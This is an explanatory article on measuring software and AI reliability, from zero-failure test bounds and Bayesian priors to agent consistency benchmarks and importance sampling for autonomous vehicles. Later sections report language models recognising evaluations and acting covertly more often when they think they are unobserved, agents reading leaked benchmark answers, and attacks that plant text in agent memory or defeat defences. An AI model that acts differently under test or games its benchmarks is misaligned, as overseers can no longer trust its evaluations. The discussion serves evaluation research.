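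In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at the argument and found that it still held, although computers had become far faster. Engineers can now simulate enormous numbers of tests, but after billions of them the main doubt is whether the simulated set-up and the oracle are right. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant was allowed to fail once in 10 million demands, and the one for a newer reactor design only once in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini also pointed out that they had never given a fixed limit, such as 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand, beyond which nobody can validate software, though other writers often credit them with one. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owners can pay for.

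### Test-driving

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the zero-failure bound, the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

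That only shows that the cars are no worse than people. Measuring their death rate to within 20% takes far more driving, because the testers need to observe about 96 deaths. At the human death rate, this would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Safer cars would need even more testing because they would cause fewer deaths per mile.

Less serious events are much easier to test for. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without such an event would be enough to show that self-driving cars do better. Accepting a lower confidence level also reduces the testing needed. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components, which cuts the failure-free testing required from 3/*p* to about 0.7/*p*.

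Derek Jones called the 400-year figure silly on an engineering mailing list, arguing that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, answered that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether a vehicle is safe enough for mass use to begin. A fleet of 100,000 cars on public roads is already mass use. Jones's arithmetic is right, but his test would show whether the decision to allow mass use was a good one only after it had been made, and other road users would bear the risk in the meantime.

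### Using what engineers know before the test

Engineers have some reason to trust a car before it goes on the road, because they have analysed its design and run simulations. Bayesian inference can combine this earlier evidence with the test mileage. It starts from a prior distribution, which assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates before the test, and updates those probabilities with the results. This gives a probability that the failure rate is below the limit, which the zero-failure bound can't provide.

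But engineers seldom have grounds for a complete prior. They may be 90% sure that a car meets its design goal but have no idea how to divide the other 10% among worse failure rates. If they fill the gap with a convenient curve, they add unjustified assumptions. These do little harm when the data include many failures, but they can determine the answer when there are few or none, as in safety testing.

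Conservative Bayesian inference requires engineers to state only the prior beliefs they can defend, for example that with probability *θ* the failure rate is no higher than a goal *ε*. Infinitely many priors fit this statement, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the final claim.

Suppose the claim is a failure rate of at most *p*, which is looser than the goal *ε*, and the test produces no failures. Zhao and colleagues prove that the least favourable prior then has just two points, with probability *θ* at exactly *ε* and the remaining 1 − *θ* just above *p*. Under this prior, systems that meet the goal do no better than *ε*, and those that violate the claim fail only slightly more often than *p*, so testing takes as long as possible to expose the violations.

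The sum is now short. Before the test, the odds in favour of the claim are *θ*/(1 − *θ*). Over *n* failure-free miles, the odds grow by a factor of about e raised to the power (*p* − *ε*)*n*. To end with confidence *c*, the engineers need odds of *c*/(1 − *c*), so:

*n* ≈ ln[ *c*(1 − *θ*) / ((1 − *c*)*θ*) ] / (*p* − *ε*)

Zhao and colleagues apply this to the claim that a car is as safe as a human driver, with a design goal a hundred times stricter. If the engineers are 90% sure beforehand that the car meets the goal, they need 69 million miles without a death for 95% confidence, a quarter of the RAND figure. If they are only 10% sure, they need 476 million. By the same formula, a prior of about 50% requires the same mileage as RAND's method. The two kinds of confidence mean different things, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they show how much the required mileage depends on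 the prior.

Even with the 90% prior, no amount of failure-free driving can support a claim stricter than the goal, because the engineers said nothing about rates below it. A single death also raises the requirement for a claim of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per mile to 3.9 billion miles with the same prior. This is because the least favourable prior changes after a death. Under the new one, every car that meets the goal is almost perfect, with one death in 10¹⁵ miles, which Zhao and colleagues set as the best that current vehicle technology could achieve. Such a car would hardly ever kill anyone, so the death is strong evidence against the engineers' hypothesis that the car meets the goal.

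The most pessimistic prior also depends on the claim. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) derive this prior for the claim that a program will handle its next *m* demands without failure. It differs from the most pessimistic prior for the claim that the failure rate is below a given limit. Using the prior for one claim to assess the other gives an answer that is too optimistic.

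The method can apply evidence from an old version of the car to a new one, or from one city to another, but the evidence counts for less. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million miles. If the engineers are certain that the new version is at least as safe, it needs no further driving. If they are 99% sure, it needs another 19 million miles. If they are 80% sure, it needs 170 million, more than the old version did, because the old version had a 90% prior of its own and the new one has only the engineers' 80% confidence that it is at least as safe. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives a smaller example of old evidence counting for less. With 200 failure-free scenarios in the new conditions, adding 1,000 from the old conditions raises the confidence only from 84.4% to 89.9%, and further old scenarios add almost nothing.

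### Confidence built up in stages

Aircraft are certified without a million years of testing, and they have an excellent record. Bloomfield and Rushby explain how this can be reasonable. They begin with a rule for a system when engineers know nothing about it except its test record. If it has run for *n* hours without a failure, it has about a 50% chance of running for another *n* without one. One way to derive the rule is to treat all failure rates as equally likely before the test. The chance of *m* more failure-free hours is then roughly *n*/(*n* + *m*), which is one half when *m* equals *n* and about 9% when *m* is ten times *n*.

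Strong assurance changes this. If engineers have examined the software so thoroughly that they are 95% sure it has no dangerous faults, Bloomfield and Rushby say that *n* hours without failure make another 10*n* likely. The theory behind this comes from Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*. If *F* is the probability that the software is free of faults, and *q* is its failure rate if it isn't, then:

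probability of surviving *n* demands = *F* + (1 − *F*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ

Software without faults never fails, so the first term stays the same however large *n* is. Before any testing, an *F* of 95% already gives the software at least a 95% chance of never failing. Testing adds little to this. For the worst possible *q*, *n* hours without failure raise the chance of surviving another 10*n* to at least 96%. Most of the tenfold gain therefore comes from the prior, and the tests mainly protect against the possibility that the software has faults and fails often.

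A second idea, building confidence in stages, makes the testing feasible. An aircraft type needs about 10⁹ failure-free hours over its whole life, but nobody needs to be confident about all of them when it enters service. In the first year only a few aircraft fly, perhaps for 10⁵ hours in total. With the tenfold gain, 10⁴ hours of failure-free testing are enough to cover that year, and ten copies can finish them in six weeks. If the first year passes without a failure, its 10⁵ hours support the next 10⁶, and so on as the fleet grows.

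Rushby and colleagues claim that this is the first scientific explanation of why software certification works in some industries, particularly commercial aviation. It is still a hypothesis in their paper, and they propose to test it by asking certifiers how many of 100 approved systems they would expect ever to fail, and by counting how many systems in service have never failed. Littlewood and Strigini had complained three years earlier that engineers don't collect this sort of evidence, such as how often a property "proved" about a program later turns out to be false. The 95% may well be right for flight software, given how rarely it has caused accidents, but it is a judgement about a whole industry's methods and not a measurement.

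### Do AI systems qualify?

Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that engineers can use conservative Bayesian inference for systems with learned components. The method requires a strong prior, and engineers have no basis for one because they can't say why a neural network is correct.

The case against AI is even stronger than they put it for the version of the theory that needs freedom from faults. A fraud model that gets 99.9% of its test cases right is already known to have faults, and so is a language model that answers the same question correctly on four tries out of five. *F* is then zero, so the first term disappears and the chance of survival shrinks towards zero as *n* grows.

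Zhao and colleagues need only a weaker belief, that the failure rate probably meets a goal, and this is at least possible for a learned system. They suggest it could be based on the share of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that turned out to be as good as their makers expected. Conventional safety software has decades of such history, but a new AI model has only a few predecessors, which often differ from it in size, training data and use. Developers can test the model very thoroughly in advance and base the prior belief on the results, but they can't then use the same results to update it.

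Zhao and colleagues expect the 90% prior confidence to come mostly from simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can build without machine learning and verify by ordinary means. This seems more promising than trying to establish that confidence in the learned part of the car, but it covers only failures that the conventional subsystems can catch.

Without such a part, an AI developer's prior is closer to 10% than to 90%, so the system needs more failure-free testing than the simple bound suggests. Strigini writes that confidence after safe operation "depends heavily on what confidence you can have before it".

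### When tests are not independent

So far, each test has counted as separate evidence, but failures can come in bunches. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives several reasons. A car that drives into fog can make one mistake after another until it comes out. A first error may corrupt a program's memory and cause the next one. An aircraft in worsening weather faces increasingly difficult conditions.

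Errors that come in runs can greatly increase the testing needed. Suppose the bank's model makes serious errors only 100 in a row. A model exactly at the limit then starts such a run only a hundredth as often as it would make single errors. The bank therefore needs to test a hundred times as many payments to have the same chance of seeing an error, 945 billion instead of 9.5 billion.

Salako and Zhao extend conservative Bayesian inference to engineers who are unsure whether their tests are independent. They find that a system that passes every test sometimes deserves less confidence than one that fails a few. A long run without failures may mean that the system is reliable, or that failures arrive in rare, long bursts and the test ended before one began. A few isolated failures are evidence against such bursts. Testing can even be futile if the engineers don't start with enough confidence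 in the system, because good results eventually lower that confidence by fitting the pessimistic explanation too well. Salako and Zhao also find that assuming independence is sometimes harmless, so engineers have to check its effect case by case.

Daniels and Tudor go further and reject failure rates for software altogether. They argue that a program always fails in the same circumstances, so running it repeatedly isn't like tossing a coin. One of their examples is a counter that can hold numbers up to 65,535 and then returns to zero. A program that uses it may work perfectly 65,535 times and then always fail the next time. Another example is a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without a failure, then fails on 29 February 2020. They also point out that running a million copies for an hour each doesn't show that any copy can run for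 two hours.

The usual reply is that even if the program is fixed, nobody knows when an input that makes it fail will arrive. This seems right for a fraud model with fixed weights and no memory of earlier payments. It is less convincing for an AI agent that keeps notes and builds on its earlier steps, since its thousandth action may depend on the 999 before it. For such an agent, a whole task is a better unit to count than a single action. Ladkin and Littlewood make a similar point about operating systems, where one "test" lasts from switching the machine on to switching it off. The objection doesn't justify less testing, because if Daniels and Tudor are right, the 9.5 billion cases are weaker evidence than the formula implies.

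### Where testing is enough

Most software doesn't need nine nines of reliability, and Ashmore argues that engineers give up too easily on measuring it. Claiming a failure rate of one in a million with 99% confidence takes 4.6 million failure-free tests. He runs 320 tests a second per core, so 32 cores would finish in less than eight minutes. He doesn't fully trust the exact figure this produces, but thinks an estimate within a factor of ten is good enough for most design decisions.

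He also shows how guessing a program's failure probability can mislead engineers. Suppose a machine fails if part C fails, or if program A and its mechanical backup B both fail. C fails with probability 10⁻⁵ and B with probability 10⁻². Engineers who can't measure A's failure probability sometimes enter an absurdly small figure, such as 10⁻³¹, which makes C look like the main danger. If the evidence supports only 10⁻² for A, then A and B fail together with probability 10⁻⁴, ten times as often as C, and the engineers should have been working on that pair.

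The same holds for vehicles with less demanding targets. For a farm or factory vehicle that is allowed to fail once in 1,000 miles, Zhao and colleagues' method requires fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles with a 90% prior, and RAND's requires about 3,000. Testing the bank's target for refused cards is also feasible, since it takes 47,000 payments and about five months of one person's time.

For a few programs, engineers can test every possible input instead of relying on statistics. Ashmore calculates that 32 cores could do this within a day for a program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no settings, which have about 134 million combinations. A small learned model with the same inputs would be just as easy to test if someone could state the right answer for each combination. Engineers can't test image models this way, because even a greyscale image of 10 by 10 pixels has about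 10²⁴⁰ possible versions.

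## Why test results may not hold in use

The test lengths in the previous section apply only if the test resembles real use. Suppose the bank's model has handled 3 million test payments without a mistake. This supports a failure rate below one in a million only if the test payments came in the same mix as real ones, the checkers knew the right answers and recorded every failure, and the model would treat the same payment the same way again. The bank also has to assume that the model won't change, nobody will search for payments it gets wrong, and the model behaves the same whether or not someone is testing it. Any of these assumptions can fail for conventional software, but there are more reasons to doubt them for learned systems.

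### Test inputs that differ from real ones

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs used to train or test a system and those it receives in use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs, and measures an accuracy of 94%. Another uses 100 of cats and 900 of dogs, and measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so on randomly chosen German pets the classifier would be right 90.7% of the time. Both testers counted correctly, and either could have reached 90.7% by weighting the results for cats and dogs by their shares of the population.

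This correction works only if the testers know which differences matter and how common each kind of input is. If the classifier also does worse on black animals at night, testers who sort their pictures only by species won't know to correct for it.

Wiesbrock's remedy is to describe the operating domain, including how likely its conditions are, before testing starts. Engineers first write an ontology, a structured list of the things a system can meet and their possible properties. For a driverless train, it covers the weather, the track, the signals and anyone near the line. There are too many combinations to give each a probability, so the engineers state only how often each property occurs and write functions for the main dependencies, such as the tendency of summer days to be warmer than winter days. An algorithm then calculates the probabilities of the combinations. Testers can use this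 model to draw test cases in realistic proportions, reweight old results or look for imbalances in the training data.

The engineers keep splitting their categories until they think the cases in each one are similar enough that it doesn't matter which they test. This assumption can be wrong for a neural network, which may react to details that no engineer thought to list. The probabilities can be wrong too. Still, the model records assumptions that testers otherwise make without noticing, so other people can check them.

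A test set with realistic proportions also contains few rare inputs. If first-time transfers abroad make up 0.1% of the bank's payments, a representative sample of 10,000 payments contains about 10 of them. Even if the system handles all 10 correctly, its failure rate on such transfers could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The bank should instead test 10,000 such transfers and give them a weight of 0.1% in the overall failure rate.

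Developers of learned systems often collect one set of examples, train the model on most of it and test on the rest. Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024), in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, point out that such a test can't detect problems caused by gaps in the data, because both parts have the same gaps. If the bank's records contain no payments made through a new phone app, the model can score 99.99% on the held-out records and still fail when customers start using the app.

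Even a small change in how a task is worded can make an AI agent less accurate. In one study, Rabanser and colleagues had a language model reword each task in five ways without changing its meaning, though real users will word their requests in many more. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the scores, 15 agents were between 76% and 96% as accurate on the reworded tasks as on the originals, so the worst affected agent succeeded about a quarter less often.

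### Wrong answer keys

A test also needs a correct answer key. τ-bench, one of the two benchmarks in the agent study, simulates a customer-service desk where agents change bookings and issue refunds. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Accuracy rose significantly across the agents when they dropped the faulty tasks. The agents also looked less overconfident, because an agent that solved a task and said so was no longer marked wrong due to an error in the key. Consistency between runs did not reliably improve, so the faulty tasks don't explain the agents' inconsistency.

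An error rate of nearly half is extreme, but as the previous section showed, even rare checking errors matter when the reliability target is strict. Checkers can re-examine apparent failures by hand, but they have no reason to re-examine payments where the model and the answer key agree, even though both may be wrong in some cases. This is a particular danger for learned systems, because the people who labelled the test cases may also have labelled the training data and passed their mistakes on to the model.

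### Incomplete records of failures

Records from real use avoid the problem of an artificial mix of inputs, but they may lack details. Records that omit the kind of failure can lead to dangerously optimistic claims. Salako and Muhammad show how this happens with a self-driving car's safety monitor, which can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger.

Suppose the engineers are 90% sure in advance that the monitor meets a goal of about one failure in 10 billion decisions. They also assume its total failure rate can't be lower than one in 10¹⁵, since no monitor is perfect. They want to be 95% confident that it fails at most once in a billion decisions. By Salako and Muhammad's formulas, which use conservative Bayesian inference, about 840 million decisions without a failure are enough. If the monitor fails once, and the record doesn't show what kind of failure it was, the engineers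 need nearly 15 billion decisions in total.

If the record shows that the failure was a false alarm, no number of further successes will be enough to support a claim that the monitor is good. The engineers have said how often a good monitor fails in total, but not how many of those failures are missed dangers and how many are false alarms. The most pessimistic belief consistent with this is that all of a good monitor's failures are missed dangers. Under that belief, a single false alarm proves that the monitor isn't a good one. Engineers whose record doesn't show the kind of failure never discover this conflict, so they eventually make a claim that the full record would not support.

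Salako and Muhammad use this belief to find out how much the engineers' stated knowledge can support, which here is very little. They don't recommend holding it. If the engineers can justify a minimum rate for each kind of failure, a finite number of decisions is enough. With a minimum of one in 10¹⁵ for both kinds, they need about 16 billion decisions after a single false alarm.

The practical remedy is therefore to record each decision with the software version, inputs and driving conditions, and to have someone judge the right answer without relying on the monitor's output. A large American field trial of connected vehicles came close to this by recording vehicle data ten times a second, with synchronised video that analysts later reviewed. The analysts' judgements can still be wrong, but Salako and Muhammad treat them as correct in their calculations.

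### Runs that give different results

An ordinary program normally gives the same output whenever it starts in the same state with the same input, but an AI agent often doesn't, even when its developers turn off deliberate randomness. A computer may add numbers in a different order depending on how many other requests it is handling, which produces tiny rounding differences. If one of these differences changes a word early in a task, the agent may then take different steps.

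Rabanser and colleagues measured this and other aspects of reliability in the 15 models mentioned earlier, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The tasks were the 26 verified τ-bench tasks and 165 from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that requires web browsing, work with files and multi-step reasoning. In further runs, the researchers used the reworded instructions, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, or changed data formats, such as by writing 14:00 as 2:00 PM. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. A separate language model searched the agents' logs for rule violations, such as a refund of the wrong amount.

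These are the lowest and highest scores among the 15 agents on the tracker.

| Measure | What it describes | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of tasks solved | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Outcome consistency | Agreement between repeated runs | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Fault robustness | Accuracy kept when tools fail | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Format robustness | Accuracy kept when data formats change | 0.82 | 1.00 |
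| Prompt robustness | Accuracy kept when instructions are reworded | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Calibration | Match between stated confidence and success rate | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Discrimination | Higher confidence in successes than in failures (0.5 is guessing) | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Overall reliability | Average of consistency, robustness and predictability | 0.69 | 0.87 |

Even the best score for outcome consistency, 0.87, leaves a good deal of variation. An agent with that score could get a different result in one run out of five on about a fifth of its tasks and never vary on the rest. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to attempt a task.

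The most accurate agent solved nearly five times as many tasks as the least accurate, but their overall reliability scores were much closer, at 0.85 and 0.69. Part of the reason is that the researchers designed the measures so that accuracy gains wouldn't automatically raise reliability. An agent that fails every task counts as perfectly consistent, for example, and the least accurate agent scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, higher than ten of the others, presumably because it repeatedly failed the same tasks. The overall score therefore shouldn't be read as the chance that an agent will do its job.

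Calibration improved clearly in recent models, meaning their average confidence is now closer to their success rate. Discrimination, the ability to distinguish tasks they will solve from tasks they will fail, generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The most accurate agent scored only 0.54 for discrimination on the tracker, barely better than guessing. Such an agent may correctly predict that it will solve 80% of its tasks, yet have almost no ability to predict which ones. On τ-bench, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 could raise their accuracy even modestly by skipping the tasks they were least confident about.

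The study covers a narrow range of tasks and uses a single software setup for each benchmark. Its safety scores depend on a language model's judgement, which can be wrong. Turning off deliberate randomness may make the agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use. Five runs are far too few to find rare failures, because an agent that fails a task 1% of the time has a 95% chance of passing all five.

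Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents with equal accuracy can differ in reliability, and the tracker supports this. Two agents that each solved about 50% of the tasks scored 0.55 and 0.67 for outcome consistency. Some people object that separate measures of reliability will become redundant as models improve, since a model that is always right is also always consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy but reply that current agents are far from it.

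Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate in *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier version of the study, that consistency and the other measures will stop mattering for high-stakes autonomous work once accuracy reaches 99.9% to 99.999%. They doubt that agents based on language models are on track to get there. They note that a straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in three years, but they reject this projection because they expect the step from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as the step from 99% to 99.9%. Two years of results from two benchmarks can't show which projection is right. Their accuracy threshold is also far too loose for the bank's target on serious errors.

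### Higher success rates and shorter tasks

The research organisation METR offers another way to distinguish a capable agent from a reliable one. It measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds four times in five.

METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, in late 2025, put the 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and the 80% horizon at 27 minutes. At 80% reliability, the model could therefore handle tasks only about a tenth as long as at 50%. For the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated 59 minutes and 15 minutes. Between the two models, the 50% horizon grew almost fivefold, while the 80% horizon less than doubled. METR has since revised its estimates, which have wide margins of error, and newer models have longer horizons,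 but a model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon.

METR fits an S-shaped curve to each model's success rate against the logarithm of the task length. If *h*₅₀ and *h*₈₀ are the two horizons, the curve gives the horizon for any other success rate *s*:

*h*(*s*) = *h*₅₀ × (*h*₈₀/*h*₅₀)ᵏ, where *k* = ln[*s*/(1 − *s*)] / ln 4

For 99% success, *k* is about 3.3. The formula then gives a task length of 7 seconds for Claude Opus 4.5 and 38 seconds for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The newer model is unlikely to be worse at easy tasks, so the curve probably can't be extended that far. Measuring a 99% horizon directly would require many more tasks and an answer key with almost no errors.

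Both horizons use success rates far below the targets for critical systems. At its 80% horizon, a model fails one task in five, while even the bank's looser target, for refused cards, requires a success rate above 99.99%. These rates aren't directly comparable, because a half-hour programming task is much harder than judging a payment. But an agent that carries out such tasks on the bank's live systems, with nobody checking, would need a success rate that METR's horizons don't cover.

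### Systems that change after the test

Earlier test results can become invalid when the model, a tool or a prompt changes, or when documents go out of date. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure from its document store. The language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician follows it. No single component seems to have failed, and a test run before the procedure became outdated would have found nothing wrong.

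Some agents also change themselves. An agent that keeps notes between tasks starts each task in a state that nobody has tested. Pan and colleagues consider systems that use their experience to make lasting changes to their own models. Such a change can affect both the system's work and how it makes later improvements. The researchers would treat each changed system as a new version that needs fresh evidence, so a system that changes every night could need a new test every day.

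Upgrading a model deliberately may not make it more reliable either. According to Princeton University, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were noticeably more accurate than the models they replaced, but no more reliable on the GAIA benchmark. A bank that upgraded because of a better benchmark score therefore could not assume that its old reliability evidence still held.

Most agents lost little accuracy when the researchers renamed data fields or rewrote dates and times, as the table shows. But the tests did not include larger disruptions, such as a database migration or a new version of an outside service.

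People can also change their behaviour while the system stays the same. If criminals switch from using stolen cards to tricking customers into transferring money, a fraud model trained on stolen-card payments will miss more fraud than it did in testing, even though its test results were correct for the payments of the time.

### Inputs chosen to cause failures

A failure rate is an average over the inputs that normally arrive, so it may not hold when an attacker looks for the inputs that fail. Suppose one in a billion possible payments makes the bank's model approve a large fraudulent transfer. A test with 3 million random payments has a 99.7% chance of missing every such payment. But a thief who discovers the right combination of details can use it a thousand times in an afternoon, and the model will fail each time.

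Image classifiers can give a different answer when an image changes too little to matter to a person. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, include such inputs in an estimate of reliability. They divide the possible inputs into small regions in which the right answer should stay the same. For each region, they estimate how often real inputs fall into it and what share of the inputs there the model gets wrong. They multiply these two numbers and add up the results across regions to estimate the chance that the model misclassifies a random input. For example, a region that receives 1% of real inputs, and where the model gets one in 1,000 wrong, adds 10⁻⁵ to the total.

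Dong and colleagues argue that knowing how common adversarial examples are is more useful than knowing whether any exist, because models are very rarely free of them and every practical application accepts some risk. This is reasonable for accidents, such as dirt on a camera lens, but not for deliberate attacks, because an attacker needs only one bad input and can search for it.

Tests with simulated attackers can also mislead if the attackers don't try hard enough. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 defences meant to stop people from manipulating language models. In most of the original tests, the reported attack success rate was near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they broke through most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

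An attacker may not need direct access to the agent. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which attackers planted text in an agent's memory, or in documents it would later retrieve, to steer its actions. Rabanser and colleagues left attacks out of their study, so their scores describe only accidental failures. A bank needs to assess attacks separately, and it can't express the result as a simple rate per payment, because the number of attacks depends on how profitable they are.

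### Behaviour that differs under test

The software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised the laboratory emissions test and cleaned the exhaust fully only while the test was running. Engineers wrote it to do that, but a language model can learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it. The ability to recognise a test is known as evaluation awareness.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025) is a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. The researchers trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to avoid covert actions, such as withholding information that matters to the task. In their tests, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation looked like a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, the models acted covertly less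 often if they believed they were being evaluated, and more often if they didn't. The researchers therefore couldn't rule out that some of the improvement came from recognising the test. If so, the rate in real use would be higher than 0.4%, by an unknown amount.

The agent study had a simpler version of this problem. Princeton University reports that some of the file paths shown to agents contained the name GAIA, which identified the test as a well-known benchmark. The answers were also in a file that the agents could open, and agents often went straight to a website that hosted a copy of the benchmark. The researchers removed the name and the answers and blocked the common websites before producing the final results. An agent that can read files and browse the web has many more such clues than a fraud model that sees only payment details.

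## Simulation, targeted search and mathematical proof

Most random test cases are easy, so they show little about rare failures. Testers can learn more from each run by deliberately choosing dangerous cases and correcting the results for that choice. They can also measure how close a system comes to failing and extrapolate to more cases than they could run. Or they can prove that a neural network behaves correctly for every input in a certain region. These methods need far fewer tests, but they rely on assumptions of their own.

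### Importance sampling

Suppose the bank's model fails on one payment in a million, and the testers want to measure this rate to within about 10%. If they draw *n* payments at random from real traffic and the failure rate is *p*, they can expect *np* failures, give or take √(*np*). The relative error is therefore about 1/√(*np*). Reducing it to 10% takes about 100 failures, and so about 100 million payments. The zero-failure bound needs only 3 million, but it gives only an upper limit on the rate.

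With importance sampling, testers run dangerous cases more often than they occur in real use, then give each failure a smaller weight. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability of case *x* in real use and *q*(*x*) the probability that the testers choose it. *I*(*x*) is 1 if the system fails on the case and 0 if it doesn't. The estimate is then:

estimated *p* = (1/*n*) Σ *I*(*xᵢ*) × *P*(*xᵢ*) / *q*(*xᵢ*)

For example, suppose the model fails only on first-time transfers abroad, which make up 0.1% of payments, and gets one in a thousand of them wrong. The testers make half of their test cases such transfers. This is 500 times their share of real payments, so each failure counts as 1/500 of a failure. In 200,000 tests they can expect 100 failures, and 100 × 1/500 ÷ 200,000 gives the correct overall failure rate of one in a million. At one minute per case, one person could check the results in less than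 two years, whereas finding as many failures among randomly chosen payments would take more than 900.

The testers must give every case that can occur in use and make the system fail some chance of being tested, or they will miss those failures completely. Even that may not be enough. Suppose the model also fails on one ordinary payment in a million, so its true failure rate is two in a million. The 200,000 tests include 100,000 ordinary payments, and about nine times out of ten the model gets all of those right. The estimate is then one in a million, half the true rate. Most of the other times, the model fails on one ordinary payment, and the estimate jumps to 11 in a million. These estimates are right on average, which statisticians call unbiased, but a single one can be badly wrong. Importance sampling works well only if the testers already know roughly where the failures are.

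### Faster crash tests

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to find failures. They simulated a self-driving car among other cars whose behaviour followed records of real driving. The network controlled when one of the other cars should do something dangerous, such as cutting in, and with what probability. Otherwise, these cars drove normally. The researchers then weighted each crash by how likely the same moves were in ordinary traffic.

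Such a network is hard to train because crashes are so rare that nearly all of its experience is useless. The researchers therefore trained it only on the moments when a crash was near. In one experiment, this meant discarding 99.3% of the time steps.

The table shows how many tests they needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

| Setting | Tests in ordinary traffic | Tests with the trained network | Reduction |
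|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000 times |

On the two-lane highway, the car crashed in about three tests out of 1,000, compared with 1.6 out of 10 million in ordinary traffic. Each test crash therefore counted, on average, as about 1/20,000 of a crash in ordinary traffic. In the track tests, Feng and colleagues used a real car surrounded by virtual traffic, which the car's software treated as real.

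If the car were prone to a rare kind of crash that the network hadn't learned to provoke, the 117 tests on the urban track would almost certainly miss it, just as the bank's testers usually missed the ordinary payments. During development, Feng and colleagues found that one way of training the network produced a test that underestimated the crash rate. They discovered this by comparing the test's estimate with results from about 234 million drives in ordinary simulated traffic. A developer who uses the method to avoid those drives can't make that comparison. However, the trained traffic also gave an accurate estimate for a second driving system, without retraining and about 1,000 times faster than ordinary simulation.

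### Finding failures and measuring how often they occur

Sometimes engineers only want to find failures so they can fix them. In adaptive stress testing, a learning program controls the disturbances in a simulator, such as sensor errors or the movements of other road users. It receives a reward when the system being tested fails and a penalty for unlikely disturbances. Over many runs, it learns to cause failures with disturbances that are as likely as possible.

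Feng and colleagues ran a similar search that rewarded only crashes. Their network controlled the eight cars nearest to the self-driving one, and each had 33 possible moves every tenth of a second, which gives over a trillion combinations each time. Ordinary training got stuck from the beginning, but training on the dangerous moments alone found several kinds of crash. In one, a car cut in ahead, a second moved over from the left and a third accelerated from behind, so the self-driving car had nowhere to go.

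Engineers can learn from such a crash, but they can't tell from the search how often it would happen, since three human drivers may almost never make these moves together. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the same limitation for language models. A search may find behaviour too rare to occur in use, or miss behaviour because it looked in the wrong place or stopped too early. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) also notes that searching for extreme failures shows where and how a model fails, but not how likely those failures are.

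*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) treats estimation and exploration as separate tasks, and a developer usually needs both. If a search finds a phrase that makes the bank's model release a fraudulent transfer, the bank should fix the problem without waiting for an estimate of the failure rate. But the number of failures found depends on how long and how well the developer searched, so the developer can't derive a failure rate from that number, even if it is zero.

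### Errors in the simulator

Importance sampling measures the failure rate in the simulator, which may differ from the rate on the road. When Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, they mean that the estimates match, on average, those from ordinary simulated traffic. They argue that this traffic represents real driving because they built it from real records. But it covers only part of what a car can meet. One scheme divides driving scenarios into six layers, and Feng and colleagues mainly simulated two of them, the shape of the road and the movements of other vehicles, rather than others such as weather.

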